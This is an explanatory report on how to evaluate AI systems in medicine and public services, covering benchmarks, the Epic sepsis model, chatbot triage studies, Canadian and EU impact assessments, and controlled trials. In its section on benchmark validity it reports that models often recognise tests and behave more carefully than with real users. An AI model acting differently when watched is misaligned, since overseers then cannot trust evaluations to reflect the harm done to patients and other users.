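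Test sets often contain a much higher share of rare cases than real life does. The six AI models in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* chose the right level of urgency 89% of the time. Half of the 50 test cases were emergencies, so a program that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50%. The models recognised emergencies well but more often confused routine appointments with care at home. If most real patients have minor problems, the models' accuracy in practice would probably be below 89%.

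### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that makes hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals installed the model.

The usual measure for such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 study by a University of Michigan team, reported an AUC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the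 model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its positive predictions were right.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which the team considered imprecise. Epic's sepsis model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection, so some of the model's score may reflect what staff already knew.

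AUCs at other hospitals ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Pooling three studies, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found an AUC of 0.65.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and this time later testing supported the company's accuracy figures. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. But when they set the alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis.

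Two of the sites show how the base rate affects the share of alerts that are correct. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the model had an AUC of 0.92 and wrongly flagged 4% of patients without sepsis. At Oregon Health & Science University, its AUC was 0.85 and it wrongly flagged 12%. Yet 20% of its alerts were correct in Cleveland, compared with 26% in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common in Cleveland.

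The scores also don't cover patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour without a blood count. The researchers excluded them because the model isn't reliable that early without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. A trial would be needed to show whether the new version saves lives. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

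### What happens when people use the model

Unlike a hospital alert, which goes to trained staff, a chatbot's medical advice usually goes straight to the patient. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference the user makes. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that could explain the symptoms.

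The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave each one or two scenarios. They randomly assigned people to use one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to join a control group, whose members could use any method they normally would at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew. Each group produced 600 answers.

Given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing what to do and worse at naming relevant conditions, which the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of doing.

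The conversations show where the correct answers were lost.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a person | Person named one afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

Part of the loss came from what people told the models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message left out important information, and the person supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but a model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

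The rest of the loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and people then listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. People were therefore barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. *But it sounded confident*, a study of about 100 people, similarly concluded that users can't reliably spot inaccurate medical advice and that disclaimers are not a dependable safeguard.

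Neither of two common tests predicted these failures. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers also replaced the people with AI models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did well on different scenarios than real people did.

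The participants acted out a scenario for £2.25, whereas someone with real chest pain may try harder or panic. The models are also old, since the study ran from August to October 2024.

### Studies with newer models

Newer chatbots may lose less information at the start. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) cites OpenAI data in which ChatGPT now asks follow-up questions about six times as often as before. There is good evidence that questions help. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a symptom chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four drew out more details. In the cases that doctors checked, those four were about 28% more accurate on average, where "accurate" means that the chatbot's top five diagnoses included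 the one the user had received from a clinician.

The SymptomAI study used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is no longer new. It also measured the AI's list of diagnoses but not what users concluded from it. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) makes the related criticism that most medical tests of LLMs begin after somebody has turned a patient's vague account into a tidy case. It cites an older study of 80 outpatients in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66.

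A dispute over ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, shows how much a test's design can affect its result. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) found that in 52% of emergencies, ChatGPT Health told patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when they should have gone to the emergency department.

That figure comes from 64 responses to variations on only four test cases, which covered an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate check on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses. Pooling the two sets would give an error rate of 17%.

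The chatbot in the test also had to answer with a single letter from A to D and could not ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tried other formats on several leading models in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). On their own test case about asthma, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely.

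Free-text answers didn't always score better. When the team ran the original four emergency cases through six models, under-triage was 17% with the original format and 50% with free text. Every free-text answer marked as an error advised same-day care, which the scorers counted as too slow. Whether that advice would hurt anyone depends on how quickly the patient could get an appointment.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that 52% isn't a stable estimate of how often systems like ChatGPT Health miss emergencies. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself, so they haven't shown that it is safe. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real patients would fare worse than the test cases because they leave out symptoms and misapply advice, and the 2024 experiment supports this. Their critics reply that a real chatbot can ask a patient for more information, and SymptomAI gives this some support. To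 support a claim about harm, a study would need to measure what ordinary people decided to do after talking to a leading 2026 model, and none of these newer studies did.

### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim to

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is good evidence of what it is supposed to measure. A multiple-choice exam that validly tests medical knowledge may still be a poor test of whether a chatbot is safe for patients.

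In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 53% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid. Where papers defined what they were measuring, nearly half of the definitions were contested, including those of "harmlessness", so two companies could both report that their chatbot is 98% harmless and mean different things. The papers date from 2024 or earlier, and newer benchmarks may be better.

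Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A system that gets 190 of 200 questions right scores 95%, but its true accuracy on questions of that kind could plausibly be from about 91% to 97%. Its error rate could therefore be from about 3% to 9%, and three times as many people would be exposed to a mistake at the higher rate as at the lower one.

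How developers choose the questions also affects what a score can show. About 38% of the benchmarks reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, so a model is more likely to have seen the questions in training. Exam questions can also be unrepresentative. *Measuring what Matters* gives the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and therefore uses convenient numbers. A good score on it wouldn't predict how a model handles larger numbers.

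Models in 2026 also often recognise when they are being tested, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues note that they behave differently when they do. If a model is more careful during a test than with customers, its score will understate the errors it makes in use. Adding more test cases doesn't help if the model recognises those too. Having experts score a random sample of real conversations avoids most of the problem, but this can only be done once the system is in use.

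### What test scores can support

A test can show that a system isn't ready. ChatGPT Health has a banner that directs people in crisis to a suicide helpline. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave it a message from a man with suicidal thoughts who had a method in mind, and the banner appeared in all 16 responses. When they added normal laboratory results to the same message, the banner appeared in none of 16 responses. This shows that the safeguard was unreliable, however often such messages occur. Passing the test would have been much weaker evidence that the safeguard was reliable, because the banner could still fail on messages the researchers didn't try. A failure is also weaker evidence when the test format may have caused it, as with the single-letter answers.

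Test scores are also useful for comparing versions of a model. Wong and colleagues could compare both versions of Epic's sepsis model on the same patients, because the old version kept calculating scores in the background after the new one took over the alerts. The new version did better on every measure at all four health systems. Any flaw in how the researchers defined sepsis applied to both versions, so it is unlikely to explain the whole difference. A hospital still using the old version would struggle to defend that choice on grounds of accuracy.

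Breaking a score down can reveal groups of cases that a system handles badly. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4.7% of all responses and 8% of responses to high-risk questions. For Grok 4.1, the figures were 13.3% and 22%. An operator that published only the overall rate would understate the risk to patients with high-risk questions.

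Small groups give imprecise results. There were only 50 high-risk responses per chatbot, so ChatGPT's true rate for such questions could be from about 2% to 19%. The same problem affects claims of equal treatment. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant difference in under-triage between Black and white patients, but their data were compatible with a rate for Black patients between 8 percentage points lower and 14 points higher.

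## Impact and rights assessments made before deployment

Test scores describe a system's errors, while impact assessments identify whom those errors could hurt and what to do about it. These assessments are normally made before the system goes into use, so they consist mostly of predictions. A good assessment can prevent harm by making officials think about it early, but its predictions can't show that the system does little harm in use.

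### Canada's questionnaire

In 2019 Canada introduced rules for automated systems that federal departments use in decisions about the people they serve. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes a senior official in each department responsible for assessing these systems. The rules apply even if a human makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

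The team planning a system fills in an online questionnaire at the start of the design phase. The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps the team has taken to manage it. Answers earn points according to how much risk they add or reduce. The table shows the six risk areas, with scores for an invented system that helps decide disability benefit claims.

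| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 33 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 29 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 95 |

The example's raw score is 95 out of 169, or 56%. The team can also earn up to 77 mitigation points for steps such as consulting outsiders, testing data for bias and keeping a log of decisions. If it earns at least 80% of these points, which takes 62, the raw score falls by 15%. The example's score would then drop to 80.75, or 48%, but with 61 points it would stay at 56%.

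The percentage determines the system's impact level, which determines what the department must do. The duties below come from the directive's 2023 text.

| Level | Score | Expert reviewers | Final decision | Approval to operate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | None | Software may decide alone | No special approval |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one | Software may decide alone | No special approval |
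| III: high | 51–75% | At least one | A person must decide | Deputy head of the department |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two | A person must decide | Treasury Board |

In the example, one mitigation point moves the system from level III to level II. The department would no longer need its deputy head's approval, and the software could refuse a claim without human involvement. A team can earn mitigation points for letting staff override the system, so an override that staff might never use could help remove the requirement that a person make the decision.

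From level II upwards, the department must tell people that it uses automation. At levels III and IV, it must also publish a description of the system and explain any refusal to the person concerned.

The team completes the questionnaire again before launch so that the answers describe the system it built. It then publishes the result. It must review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

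For systems at level II or above, experts also check the assessment before launch. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* tells them to compare the assessment's answers with the department's documents and, if they find a discrepancy, to pause the review until the department has dealt with it. They also look at data quality, fairness, privacy and security. The department then publishes their report or a plain-language summary. This is a weaker check than an independent audit because the department chooses the reviewers and may pay them, although they must disclose conflicts of interest. Reviewers don't have to reproduce the system's results.

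The scoring has three weaknesses. First, the department's own answers determine whether anyone else checks them, because a system scored at level I needs no peer review.

The second is that a team that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the lowest-scoring option. On risk questions, not knowing therefore counts as low risk. A team that has never studied whether its system disadvantages disabled people could score lower than one that studied this and found a problem.

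Third, adding up points can hide a severe harm. Suppose a system got all 52 points for impact and all eight for the type of decision, but none in the other four areas. Its score would be 36%, which is level II, or "moderate impact". A real system would probably earn some points elsewhere, but questions about data still count for more in total than questions about what could happen to people.

### How a rights assessment differs

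Assessors start a rights assessment by listing the groups of people the system could wrong and the rights at stake, such as privacy, equal treatment and a fair hearing. For each possible violation, they judge how serious it would be, how many people it would affect and whether it would be reversible.

Suppose a new benefits system pays 100,000 people a week sooner but wrongly cuts off 20 others, who lose their homes. The average claimant may well be better off, and the harm rate is only 0.02%. A rights assessor would still treat the 20 evictions as a serious problem, because paying other people sooner doesn't help those who were evicted.

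A rights assessor also considers a deployment's benefits. Governments may limit most rights if they have a legitimate aim, no less intrusive method would work, and the interference is proportionate to the aim. For example, a city might justify collecting some personal data to catch welfare fraud. But it has to justify each interference separately, and a few rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no exceptions.

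The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted a method of this kind called HUDERIA in 2024. Assessors first study the system and the setting in which people will use it, to identify possible risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They then consult people it may affect. Next they rate each potential harm by how serious it is, how many people it would affect, how reversible it is and how likely it is. Finally they plan how to prevent or repair the harm, and they repeat the work as the system or its setting changes. Governments do not have to use HUDERIA.

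The ratings still depend on judgement. Two assessors could disagree about whether a wrongful fraud investigation is grave or moderate, and no formula would settle it. But with separate ratings, a reader can at least see which harm the assessors disagree about, which isn't visible in a single total.

### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

Article 27 of the EU AI Act makes a rights assessment compulsory for some organisations that use high-risk AI. It applies to public bodies, to private companies that provide public services, and to companies that use AI to assess people's credit or to price life and health insurance. Before first using such a system, the organisation must describe:

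- how it will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific harms those groups could suffer
- how humans will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The organisation must send the results to the national authority that supervises the market and update the assessment when any of these details change. It does not need the authority's approval.

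Under the original Act, these duties would have applied from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems that Article 27 covers. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) advised businesses to treat the delay as extra time to comply, since the obligations remain largely intact. The Council of the EU has since given the package final approval, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

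ECNL's *AI Omnibus*, a critique by a group that campaigns for civic freedoms, points out that systems already on the market before that date are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them. ECNL expects some companies to rush products out before the deadline. The exemption is narrower for public authorities, because the 2024 Act requires their older systems to comply by August 2030.

The Omnibus also weakened a duty that many assessments depend on. Companies now have to support their staff in learning about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough. An assessment that relies on an official to catch the system's mistakes is less convincing if the official doesn't understand how the system fails.

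### The Dutch pilots

Dutch public bodies have tried a similar assessment, the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), which Utrecht University developed for the interior ministry. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports on 15 pilots that began in 2023. The participants included the tax authority, the military police and several cities. Groups of three to 20 people with legal, ethical and technical knowledge worked through the questions with an outside moderator, usually for about five hours in total.

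Most participants liked it, including people who had doubted it would be useful. One said the process had "brought things to light that an organisation needs to take action on". In some pilots, the group found no threat to fundamental rights but did find other ethical problems serious enough to raise with the people responsible for the system. This is good evidence that a structured conversation can reveal problems a project team has missed.

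Participants also complained that the process took too long and that some questions were unclear or irrelevant. Many didn't know when an answer was good enough. Straatman and colleagues worried that organisations would treat FRAIA as a "checkbox" and write whatever would get a system approved. They concluded that a bad result is a reason to change or abandon a system, but a good result isn't a sufficient reason to go ahead. They therefore considered FRAIA inadequate as proof that an organisation had met its obligations.

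Almost all the organisations assessed a system that they had already built or put into use. By then, changing the design is expensive and the people who made it have a reason to defend it. The same problem occurs in policymaking. The Scottish Government's literature review *Impact assessment in governments* cites several studies in which officials assessed a policy after making the main decisions about it.

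The positive feedback may not apply to other organisations, because the participants had all volunteered. Straatman and colleagues note that volunteering also made very risky or controversial systems less likely to appear in the pilots. Utrecht University helped evaluate a tool it had designed, and generally didn't have access to the completed assessments. The pilots therefore show what participants thought of the process, but not whether the participants predicted harm correctly or prevented any.

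### What Canadian departments publish

Canada's rules let people see how officials answer the questions. One published example is Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning model that sorts employment insurance claims. When new information arrives about an old claim, an officer may need to recalculate the benefit. The department receives about 300,000 of these tasks a year. The model predicts whether the benefit would rise, fall or stay the same, so the department can close the "no change" cases and officers can concentrate on the others.

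Under an older version of the questionnaire, the model got a raw score of 30 and was placed at level I. It needed no peer review, and the department didn't have to notify claimants about it. The department consulted its own lawyers, policy staff and privacy office but nobody outside government. It answered "no" when asked whether the clients were particularly vulnerable, although many people who claim employment insurance have just lost their jobs.

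The respondent gave the same paragraph three times to justify predicting brief, reversible effects, little impact on rights, and little impact on dignity and equality. That paragraph described the benefits of reducing the backlog and freeing officers for more important cases, but not how the system could hurt someone.

In the most useful answer, which concerns money, the respondent wrote that the model identifies claims with no change "at a rate of 90%", and that the worst outcome would be to classify someone owed a higher benefit as "no change". But the 90% is ambiguous. If 90% of the cases that the model labels "no change" really have no change, closing 100,000 of them would leave 10,000 wrong benefits in place, some of them too low. If instead the model correctly labels 90% of the true "no change" cases, we can't tell from the figure how many of the closed cases are wrong.

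As safeguards, the department's staff recheck a random selection of "no change" cases, and an officer recalculates the benefit if the claimant asks about it. This supports the claim that errors are reversible, but only for people who ask or whose cases are in the sample. The low score removed the duty to tell claimants that software closed their cases, and a claimant who doesn't know this has little reason to ask.

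Few such assessments are available. Canadian agencies had published 22 by August 2024, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group. Nearly half concerned the immigration department. Officials who run the Canadian scheme said in the group's *AI Governance on the Ground* that assessments improve when lawyers and subject specialists work on them alongside technical staff.

In November 2025, the government released a register of its AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 federal bodies. About 86% of the systems were intended for government employees. The entries emphasised efficiency and technical capabilities, and gave little information about errors, training or how staff should treat the output. Few entries mentioned a completed impact assessment. The paper also cites a separate count, in which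 only 4% of 303 automated government tools had a publicly available assessment.

Departments didn't necessarily break the rules in the other 96% of cases. A translation tool doesn't normally make decisions about anyone, so it needs no assessment, and a system still in development may not need to publish one yet. But outsiders can't tell how many assessments are missing, because the register doesn't reliably show which systems need one. It also doesn't list every important tool by name. For example, Das and colleagues couldn't find Chinook, software that the immigration department has used to process visa applications.

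### ArriveCAN: a prediction and its outcome

Travellers entering Canada during the COVID-19 pandemic used the ArriveCAN app to submit their vaccination details. In October 2021, the government published an assessment of the app's recognition of vaccination proofs, according to the Open Government Portal. Officials placed the feature at level II, reasoning that if the app failed to recognise a document, a border officer would inspect it and correct the result, so any effect would be "both reversible and brief in duration".

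The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023) reports that on 28 June 2022 the border agency released a new version of the app with a bug. If people using Apple devices saved a form at a certain point and returned to it later, the app recorded them as not exempt from quarantine, even if they were fully vaccinated. About 10,200 people then received messages telling them to quarantine and warning of fines of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars.

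A border officer checked these travellers, as the assessment had predicted. But the officer used a separate program, which correctly showed that they were exempt and didn't display the app's mistake. The officer saw no error to correct, so the app kept the wrong record and sent the messages automatically.

The agency took 16 days to identify the bug and another six to fix it. It told everyone affected on 26 July, four weeks after the first messages. For someone who obeyed a 14-day quarantine order, the correction could have come after the quarantine had ended. The agency also refused at first to correct its stored records, and corrected them only when the Privacy Commissioner's findings went to Parliament in May 2023.

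The bug was unrelated to machine learning, and the assessment concerned a different way the app could fail. The agency had run more than 1,800 test cases on the new version, and it argued that no organisation can find every error before a release. The Privacy Commissioner agreed that perfection was impossible, but noted that the agency already knew this type of error could occur. Two months before the bug appeared, the app's contact page had offered a form for vaccinated people who had wrongly received quarantine notices.

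The error affected only 0.5% of the forms submitted during those weeks, and the agency said that routine monitoring would probably not have detected it. A rights assessor would have given more weight to the severity of each error, which could wrongly confine a person to their home. That would have been a reason to test the quarantine messages especially thoroughly and to require an officer to confirm each one before the app could send it. The Privacy Commissioner recommended both kinds of safeguard.

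The ArriveCAN case is also a good argument for written assessments. Officials had recorded why they expected the harm to be small, so an investigator could identify the assumption that failed, which was that border officers would catch the app's mistakes. Without that record, the agency could more easily have denied relying on that assumption.

### What would make an assessment evidence

Even if nobody treats an assessment as proof, it can reveal a problem while the design is still easy to change, and it makes a particular official answerable for the decision to proceed. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* supports assessments because they create this accountability, after the institute worked with Britain's National Health Service to try them in healthcare.

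However, an assessment can support a claim of limited harm only if it makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong. "Little to no impact" is too vague because almost any result would fit it. The table pairs three answers from the employment insurance assessment with invented predictions that someone could check.

| Answer in the assessment | A prediction that someone could check |
| --- | --- |
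| Little to no impact on economic interests | Fewer than 1 in 100 closed cases should have led to a higher benefit |
| Effects are reversible and brief | At least 95% of underpaid claimants receive the missing money within 60 days |
| Clients are not particularly vulnerable | Errors are no more common among disabled claimants than among others |

The department could test the first prediction by having officers recalculate 1,000 randomly chosen closed cases. If they found four underpaid claimants, the 95% upper bound on the underpayment rate would be about 9 in 1,000 and the prediction would pass, but it would fail if they found 20. The department already makes random checks, so it would mainly need to check enough cases and publish the results. The officers shouldn't know what the model predicted, and someone outside the project should choose the sample.

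The second prediction is harder to test, because the department doesn't know about most underpaid claimants unless it looks for them. It would need to follow the people found in the random sample as well as those who complained. Measuring repair only among people who complained would make it look better than it is, since they are the most likely to get their money.

Safeguards make it harder to compare predictions with outcomes. Suppose an assessor predicts that a system will wrongly refuse 500 people, the department adds a human check, and only 50 wrongful refusals occur. The check may have worked, or the original prediction may have been far too high. The assessor should therefore predict the number of errors both with and without the check. If the department also records how often staff overrule the system, it can see whether the check caused the difference.

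People affected by a system can suggest harms that officials wouldn't think to predict, but they often take no part in the assessment. Some organisations in the Dutch pilots questioned what a citizens' panel would add, and the employment insurance team consulted nobody outside government. Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, describe an alternative, a community-based assessment of a computer vision pilot in San José, California. They also ask who should pay for this work and what organisations do with the findings. Community members could identify a serious harm and still have no power to stop the system.

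An assessment also needs a date by which someone will compare the predictions with the results, and a rule for what happens if the predictions were wrong. Canada already requires departments to monitor outcomes and update their assessments, so it could add the date and the rule without creating a new process. A department can make the first comparison in a small pilot, before the system is in full use, and stop if the predictions fail, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check, its model for screening welfare applications.

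## Controlled trials and staged pilots

A trial or a small live pilot can test the predictions in an impact assessment before the system reaches everyone. It can also show whether people would have suffered the same harm without the system.

### Why a comparison group is needed

Michigan Public (2026) describes an infant at a clinic in Nairobi whose heart made a whooshing sound. The clinician credits an AI tool called AI Consult with helping to catch a heart defect, and says that on any other day the child would have gone home. A critic could look for an opposing case in which a patient got worse after the AI approved the wrong treatment. Neither case would show whether the tool makes patients safer on average, because clinicians working alone also catch heart defects, and some patients get worse whoever treats them.

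In a trial of the same tool, 102 of 4,693 patients had a bad outcome within 14 days of seeing a clinician who had the AI's help, compared with 94 of 4,654 patients whose clinician worked without it. The second group provides an estimate of the harm that would have happened without the AI. The AI is responsible only for harm beyond that, not for all 102 bad outcomes.

Comparing outcomes before and after a launch is cheaper than a randomized trial, but other things change at the same time. A clinic that introduces a tool at the end of flu season will probably see fewer complications the next month whether or not the tool helps. Comparing clinicians who chose to use the tool with those who didn't can also mislead, because those who chose it may be better clinicians. Random assignment avoids both problems because, apart from chance, the groups differ only in whether they got the AI.

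### Showing that a system is no worse

A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't show that an AI system is harmless, because small trials rarely find significant differences. If 5% of decisions are wrong both with and without the AI in a trial with 500 cases per group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2.7 percentage points fewer errors to 2.7 points more. The AI could be raising the error rate from 5% to 7.7%, an increase that a trial of this size would probably miss.

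In a non-inferiority trial, researchers set a limit on acceptable extra harm, called the margin, before they see any results. The AI passes only if the confidence interval for the extra harm is entirely below the margin.

The number of cases needed in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2p(1 − p)/δ²

where p is the error rate expected in both groups and δ is the margin. For a one-sided 5% test, z₁ is 1.645, which gives a system that is worse by the full margin only a 5% chance of passing. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.842, which gives a system that is no worse an 80% chance of passing. With a 5% error rate and a margin of one percentage point,

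n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95/0.01² ≈ 5,900

Suppose a trial of this size finds errors in 5.1% of cases with the AI and 5.0% without it. The upper end of the interval for the difference is about 0.8 points, so the AI passes. If the trial finds 5.5% with the AI instead, the upper end is about 1.2 points and the AI fails. Yet the vendor could truthfully announce that the trial had found no statistically significant difference.

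Halving the margin to half a point would raise the number of cases to about 23,500 per group, which gives researchers a financial incentive to choose a wide margin. Even a one-point margin allows up to 1,000 additional wrong decisions in every 100,000. Statistics can't determine whether that is acceptable, because it depends on what a wrong decision does to the person affected. Researchers have to fix the margin in advance because otherwise they could pick one just above their result.

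Carelessness in running a trial makes the groups' results look more alike, which usually hurts a company trying to prove a benefit but helps one trying to prove that its system is no worse. If clinicians in the AI group ignore the tool, or those in the other group use its advice, the two groups will have similar results even if following the AI is dangerous.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace some of radiologists' work in breast screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The software also helped the radiologists spot possible cancers.

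A single radiologist might miss cancers that a second would have caught, so the trial counted interval cancers, meaning those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned between April 2021 and December 2022.

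| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The margin was 20%, meaning the AI would fail if the data were compatible with an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than normal. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI narrowly passed. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. By a rough calculation, two more in the AI group would have pushed the upper end of the interval past 20%.

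The trial doesn't establish that the AI achieved the 12% reduction, because the confidence interval includes no change. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, describes the reduction as nonsignificant, but ecancer's announcement, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, presents it as an effect of the AI. The trial does support the claim that using AI in this way causes at most about three more interval cancers per 10,000 women than using two radiologists, and may well prevent some. Using AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

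The researchers checked for harm before the trial ended. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women. Screening with AI had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, and the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. A large fall in detection at that point would have been a reason to stop the trial.

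A radiologist still read every mammogram, so MASAI provides no evidence about software that clears women by itself. It also wasn't designed to test whether the software reduces deaths. Finding more cancers early should save lives, but some cancers found by screening would never have harmed the woman. The expert panel thinks such cancers explain little of the increase in detection, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

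### An AI adviser in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult, the tool from the Nairobi clinic, runs inside the medical records system of Penda Health, a private network of Kenyan clinics. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, treat most patients. As an officer types notes, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads them and shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The officer can ignore both.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. They assigned officers rather than patients because an officer would carry anything learned from the AI into later visits. Research assistants phoned each patient after 3 and 14 days. A panel of family doctors then judged which patients had a "treatment failure," such as symptoms that sent them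 back to a clinic, an emergency referral, a missed diagnosis or death. Neither the callers nor the panel knew which group a patient was in.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients in the AI group, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The result probably reversed because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 585 of 675 patients were in the comparison group, while at another 1,088 of 1,489 were in the AI group. Randomising 103 officers balances the groups less reliably than randomising thousands of patients would.

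This is good evidence that the tool didn't cause a large increase in treatment failures. If the researchers had set a margin of five extra failures per 1,000 in advance, the tool would have met it. But they designed the trial to test whether the tool would halve failures, and they set no margin for harm.

The evidence about severe harm is much weaker. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other died or went to hospital. The confidence interval for the odds of such an event runs from 70% lower with the AI to 94% higher, so the results don't rule out a near doubling. Independent reviewers concluded that the tool had caused none of these events, which is reassuring, but reviewers can't always tell whether different advice would have saved someone. The researchers also lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other. Only about 100 people in each group had a bad outcome,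 so the missing patients could change the comparison.

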